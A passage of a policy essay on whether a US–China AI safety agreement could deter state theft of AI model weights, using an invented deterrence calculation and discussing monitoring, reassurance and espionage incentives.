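An agreement could reduce the fear that drives some spying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. China would get a say in the pace of American AI, but none of the chips it has asked for. Neither government welcomed the earlier version of this plan. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese side dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

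A promise not to steal would work mainly by adding to the penalty, since a country caught stealing would lose the benefits of the agreement. With a 10 percent chance of attribution, the agreement in the invented example would have to be worth 200 to China to deter theft, twice as much as the stolen model. If monitoring raised that chance to 20 percent, an agreement worth 60 would be enough. Negotiators might therefore achieve more by making theft easier to detect than by offering China more, but neither government is likely to let the other inspect its intelligence services.

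Both sides would also doubt that the promises would last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about preventing war, but two of the obstacles it describes also apply to theft. A penalty that looks large today may look small compared with what a much more powerful model could offer, and a government's intentions may change with its leaders or its power. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when rivals are unsure whether AI will bring a decisive advantage, because a modest increase in confidence might then be enough.

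An agreement to slow AI development could increase spying, because each government would want to know whether the other was complying, and an agent placed to find out might also be able to reach the weights. Independent evaluators inside the companies could openly provide some of that information, if China trusted them. Even a successful agreement would leave the cyber unit's motive largely intact, because it doesn't depend on fear of a rival's decisive advantage.
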